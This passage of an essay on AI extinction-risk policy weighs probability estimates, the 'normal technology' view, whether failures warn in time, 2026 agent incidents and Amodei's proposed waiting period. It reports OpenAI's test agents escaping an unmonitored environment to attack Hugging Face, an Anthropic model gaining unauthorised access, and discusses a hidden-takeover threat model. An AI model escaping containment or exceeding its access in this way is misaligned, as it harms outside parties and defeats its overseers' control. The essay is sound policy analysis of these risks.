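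The third paradox is that no path to disaster that a person can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence to devise. The plans that only a superintelligence could devise are therefore missing from the discussion. People can still rule some of them out, because any workable plan must obey the laws of physics.

Nielsen stresses that these obstacles would exist whether or not the fears were justified. A good reason for an argument to be vague is therefore not evidence that the danger is real. The first paradox also has limits, because experts can examine sensitive details privately, as Anthropic's biologists do, and explaining how humans might gradually lose influence doesn't make that loss more dangerous. Critics can fairly ask for more detail about those dangers.

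He also objects to the phrase "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on choices. He had heard people at AI companies use it as if their own decisions had no effect. Estimates that state their conditions avoid much of this problem. The June panel's estimates of 2 and 10 per cent, for instance, at least show that experts think the speed of progress matters.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

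Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they want governments to ignore them. Their main reason is political. A government that restricts what people can do owes them an explanation, and an expert's intuitive estimate of 10 per cent doesn't provide one. This matters most when a restriction burdens some people more than others, as it would if a government stopped companies from releasing models openly.

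Narayanan and Kapoor also think the numbers give a false impression of precision. Experts express vague fears as percentages, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again. Lina Khan, who then headed the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her estimate was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

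Because the possible losses are so large, even a small probability can seem to justify almost any measure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives the arithmetic behind the case for more research. With over eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. Gowers says he doesn't know how worried to be. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the same reasoning could lead governments to stop AI development based on a made-up number.

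The usual reply is that governments can't avoid the question, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this choice with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in cold weather. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but NASA still had to launch or wait, and could only use their rough judgement or disregard it. The paper adds that worries about tiny probabilities don't apply here, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

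Suppose a hypothetical safeguard costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If the chance without the safeguard is p, the safeguard prevents p × 0.1 × $100 trillion of damage on average, which exceeds its cost when p is above 0.1 per cent. A government that accepts the other figures but refuses to pay is acting as if p were lower than that.

People who put the risk at 0.38 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent should both accept this safeguard, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. If the safeguard cost $1 trillion, however, the risk would have to exceed 10 per cent to justify it, and only the second group should accept it. Unreliable estimates are therefore a stronger argument against expensive measures, such as a long halt to development, than against cheap ones, such as testing and incident reporting.

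Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position by a different argument. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. One of their readers replied, correctly, that the uncertainty applies in both directions and that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. Judging whether a restriction would make extinction more or less likely also means estimating the probability of an event without precedent, and Narayanan and Kapoor have no better data for this than the forecasters they criticise.

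## Whether the dangers would show themselves in time

Governments could manage without reliable probabilities if dangerous AI systems caused small failures before large ones and people learned from the small ones. Most technology has become safer that way, and several critics of the existential fears expect AI to do the same.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the fullest case for this view. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent.

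Much of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* rests on how technologies spread. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion comes only when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same name add that there is a big gap between models and products. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. If AI spreads anywhere near that slowly, people will see its failures while it still controls very little.

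Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to takeover. An AI system has little power unless people give it some, and they will normally want to see it do well in less important jobs first. A system that would turn the world into paperclips because it took orders too literally would fail at ordinary tasks long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. People can also limit a system's permissions, log what it does and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other machinery.

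Adoption has been gradual. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16 per cent of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026. But slow average adoption does not protect against a danger that needs only a few users. If a million organisations could get a model and one in a thousand used it immediately, a thousand organisations would be using it. AI companies are among the fastest adopters of their own models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI, so the attack did not depend on how widely AI products had spread.

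In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor were uneasy that interest in their essay had surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They asked how good people's evidence could be if one product changed their minds. They are right, and the same caution applies to this year's impressive releases, but it leaves open what would count against their view. They acknowledge that contradictory worldviews can each seem self-evident to the people who hold them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is true.

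### Doubts that present methods lead to superintelligence

There would be more time to learn if superintelligence needed ideas nobody has had yet. The Brookings commentary of July 2025 cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The association listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning from experience and dealing with the physical world. Brookings concluded that there was "plenty of time" to solve alignment, partly because it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

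The premise about technicians is out of date, since agents now do much of the routine research work at OpenAI. Some of the other doubts have held up better. Models are still poor at inventing training methods, and their weights still don't change as they work. The survey result is compatible with fast progress, because it concerned scaling up existing approaches, and companies have since changed their methods too.

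Brookings also described AI models as tools that do only what people tell them to. It accepted that a badly specified task could still go very wrong. That happened in the July attack, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company while working on a task, though nobody had told them to break in.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, is more dismissive. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written in September 2026, he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. That was a fair complaint about much of the public discussion. METR has since measured the acceleration at Anthropic. Its figures don't show that the process ends in superintelligence, but calling recursive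 self-improvement a rhetorical crutch doesn't rebut them.

Newport still worries about the companies. He compares OpenAI's July test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will stay on the road long enough to win a navigation challenge. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and wants someone to intervene. One of his readers objected that companies have to test unsupervised agents because rivals and criminals will use them anyway. That is a good reason both to run such tests and to isolate them properly.

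### Whether unknown dangers prove too much

Another objection is that nobody can refute a danger that nobody has described, and people could have cited unknown dangers to oppose vaccines or electric light. Refusing a technology also does unknown harm, such as leaving people with diseases that it might have cured.

Something unforeseen might happen with any technology, so that possibility alone can't justify treating AI differently. Anyone who appeals to it has to explain why surprises are more likely or worse with AI. Some of the reasons people give can be checked: engineers can't read a model's aims from its weights, models have surprised the people who trained them, and some failures might be impossible to reverse. If researchers learned to read those aims reliably, the case for special caution would be weaker.

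The prediction that dangers will become apparent in time to act needs similar support. Nobody can confirm it in advance, and a long run of small, correctable failures would look much the same whether or not the next failure could be corrected.

### What has to happen for people to learn from a failure

People can learn about a danger in time only if a smaller failure occurs first, someone recognises it, enough people agree on what it means, and they respond before the next system arrives. This process can fail for each of the dangers usually listed, though at different steps.

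A smaller failure is a useful warning only if it resembles the disaster closely enough to learn from and leaves people able to respond. There might be no failed takeover to learn from if an AI system waited until it could win, and the first use of an engineered pathogen could itself be catastrophic. But a smaller failure could still come first in either case, because systems can misjudge their chances and would-be attackers often bungle their first attempts, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

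People can recognise a danger only if there are records of it and someone reads them and has a reason to tell others. The organisers of a coup would control many of those records. If a group used a model to help make a weapon, investigators might find the weapon but never learn that the group had used a model. A gradual loss of human influence may not produce anything that looks like a failure. The only visible effects may be cheaper services and, for a while, higher pay.

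After a failure, people still have to agree on its cause, which is rarely obvious. If a thousand AI agents attack a company, the cause could be poor containment, a bad training method or both. Agreement is especially hard when human control erodes gradually, because a minister who relies on AI for drafting may regard that reliance as progress while a critic regards it as a loss of control.

Finally, noticing a danger helps only if somebody has a remedy, the authority to impose it and enough time. People who are concentrating power have little reason to use their authority against themselves. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. If a takeover went through several generations of AI, any remedy that took longer than one generation could come too late.

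Additional warnings help less when they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four stages succeeds 80 per cent of the time. One small failure then leads to a timely response in about 41 per cent of cases (0.8 to the fourth power), and with five independent failures, the chance that at least one does so is about 93 per cent. But if people disagree about all five for the same reason, there might be a single 20 per cent chance that they never agree on what any of them means. The chance of a timely response would then drop to about 78 per cent, and even an unlimited number of warnings could not raise it above 80.

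### What people did after the summer's incidents

The agent incidents of summer 2026 are the best test so far. Small failures clearly came first, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and that its immediate consequences were limited. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Anthropic had learned of unauthorised access by an internal copy of Mythos when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was at lunch in a park.

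*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) counts OpenAI's missed chances to recognize the danger among the scary details of the case. Booth's source said that OpenAI carefully monitored agents on its Codex platform, but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible.

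The public learned the cause on July 21 because OpenAI chose to disclose it. California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, but that companies lobbied against it. A threshold that high excludes most of the small failures people could learn from while the harm is still limited.

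Experts disagreed about what the incident meant. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit nuclear plant safety, told Booth that test environments like OpenAI's are notoriously insecure, and that this one was never truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain these. The two views are compatible, and both are reasons for stronger isolation, so engineers could act without settling the disagreement.

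Politicians and commentators argued more about motives, and their arguments did not require deciding why the agents had attacked. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought Trump foolish to deny that AI needed regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. By late October, Washington had begun to lose patience with the industry's leaders (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*).

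OpenAI published its findings on August 26, along with plans to improve its security, monitoring and alignment work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, credits the company with good practical steps but finds little reflection on how it makes decisions or its safety culture. That is a serious gap, because OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in June and let the test continue. Better monitoring would have alerted them sooner, but they might have made the same decision.

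Regulators have moved more slowly. In October, the CBS News article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was using its consumer protection powers to demand documents from both companies. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission could open formal investigations of both companies within weeks. Some lawyers think the European law's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

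The *Pacing the Frontier* letter is harder to count as a response. It appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, with 1,134 signatures from employees of AI companies (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It later reached 1,171 signatures, including that of OpenAI's Pachocki. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It gives as its reason that AI might soon automate AI research, and it doesn't mention the attack.

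On September 29, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. In terms of the four stages, there was a clear small failure, which people recognised late. They agreed on some of the repairs and made most of the changes voluntarily.

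### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, Amodei proposed turning some of those voluntary changes into law. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post, lists his five rules, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
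- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or use models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to stop recursive self-improvement from running out of control. It would delay a company by less than the length of the wait. Suppose a new model would let researchers work twice as fast. During a 90-day wait, they would continue at the old speed and fall behind by the amount of work they used to do in 90 days. With the new model, they could make that up in 45 days. The delay would therefore be about 45 days for each generation of models.

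Whether a wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on how quickly people can find a fault. OpenAI disclosed the attack 70 days after its agents started their first message board. METR published the findings of three outside investigators 36 days later. METR's broader assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within 90 days but not 60. A waiting period of any length helps little, though, if nobody looks for faults until it is nearly over.

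Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes how far this falls short of Amodei's own recommendation. Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. It has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, though Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional staff to alignment, security and safeguards. These steps have real costs for a company that has just sold shares to the public. But Amodei describes them as experiments, so Anthropic is free to end them.

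### Objections from both sides

Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which a big laboratory can spread over a single family of models, while other businesses customise many small ones. A business that customises a small model would probably escape Amodei's rules, which cover only frontier models. The objection applies more strongly to a start-up that has just reached the frontier and has few customers to share the cost. But exempting small models is also risky, because people can download some of them and remove the guardrails.

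Other critics think the proposal is far too weak. VandeHei and Allen report that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models altogether, and that many think the strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. MIRI wants an internationally enforced halt. If nobody has a method for aligning a superintelligence, another 90 days is unlikely to produce one. A waiting period is most useful against faults that people already know how to find.

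Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be made safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His point about rivals also counts somewhat against his own plan. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. If a wait delayed them by 45 days per generation and didn't delay Chinese companies, a six-month lead would be gone after four generations. This is presumably part of why he wants tighter export controls and cooperation with China alongside the wait.

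On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each one. They warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Such limits would address takeover more directly than a fixed number of days, but only if people could measure both the system's intelligence and the strength of the safeguards.

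### The Collingridge and evidence dilemmas

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive, as in cities that spread out around the car. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could detect and easily reverse, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

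The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a version of Collingridge's dilemma that it calls the "evidence dilemma", in which AI abilities change quickly but evidence about their risks builds up slowly. Rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting too long may leave people exposed. Collingridge expected knowledge to arrive eventually. With AI, a good study of one model may appear after companies have moved on to the next, so people could come to depend on AI while still not knowing its risks.

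Evidence of a danger can sometimes arrive before any harm. On the day Amodei published his proposal, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group, according to VandeHei and Allen. Specialists could check the mathematics themselves without guessing at a model's motives, which made agreement much easier.

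### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

Biologists once went further and stopped work before anything had gone wrong. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until people understood the hazards better.

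About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, these included sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the experiments continued without the feared harm.

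The scientists' pause in 1974 is good evidence that people can worry about unknown dangers without rejecting every technology. They paused for months, asked a specific question and went on to found an industry. The danger turned out to be small, but they had no way of knowing that at the time, and the delay did little harm.

AI companies would find it harder to pause their work than the biologists who postponed some DNA experiments did. Relatively few laboratories could do those experiments, many depended on public grants, and hardly anyone had yet invested money in the results. The biologists could also say which experiments to postpone, whereas AI developers can't yet tell which training run will produce a dangerous model. An AI pause would also be difficult to end. Biologists could test whether weakened bacteria died outside the laboratory, but nobody has a comparable test for whether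 a more capable model is safe to build.
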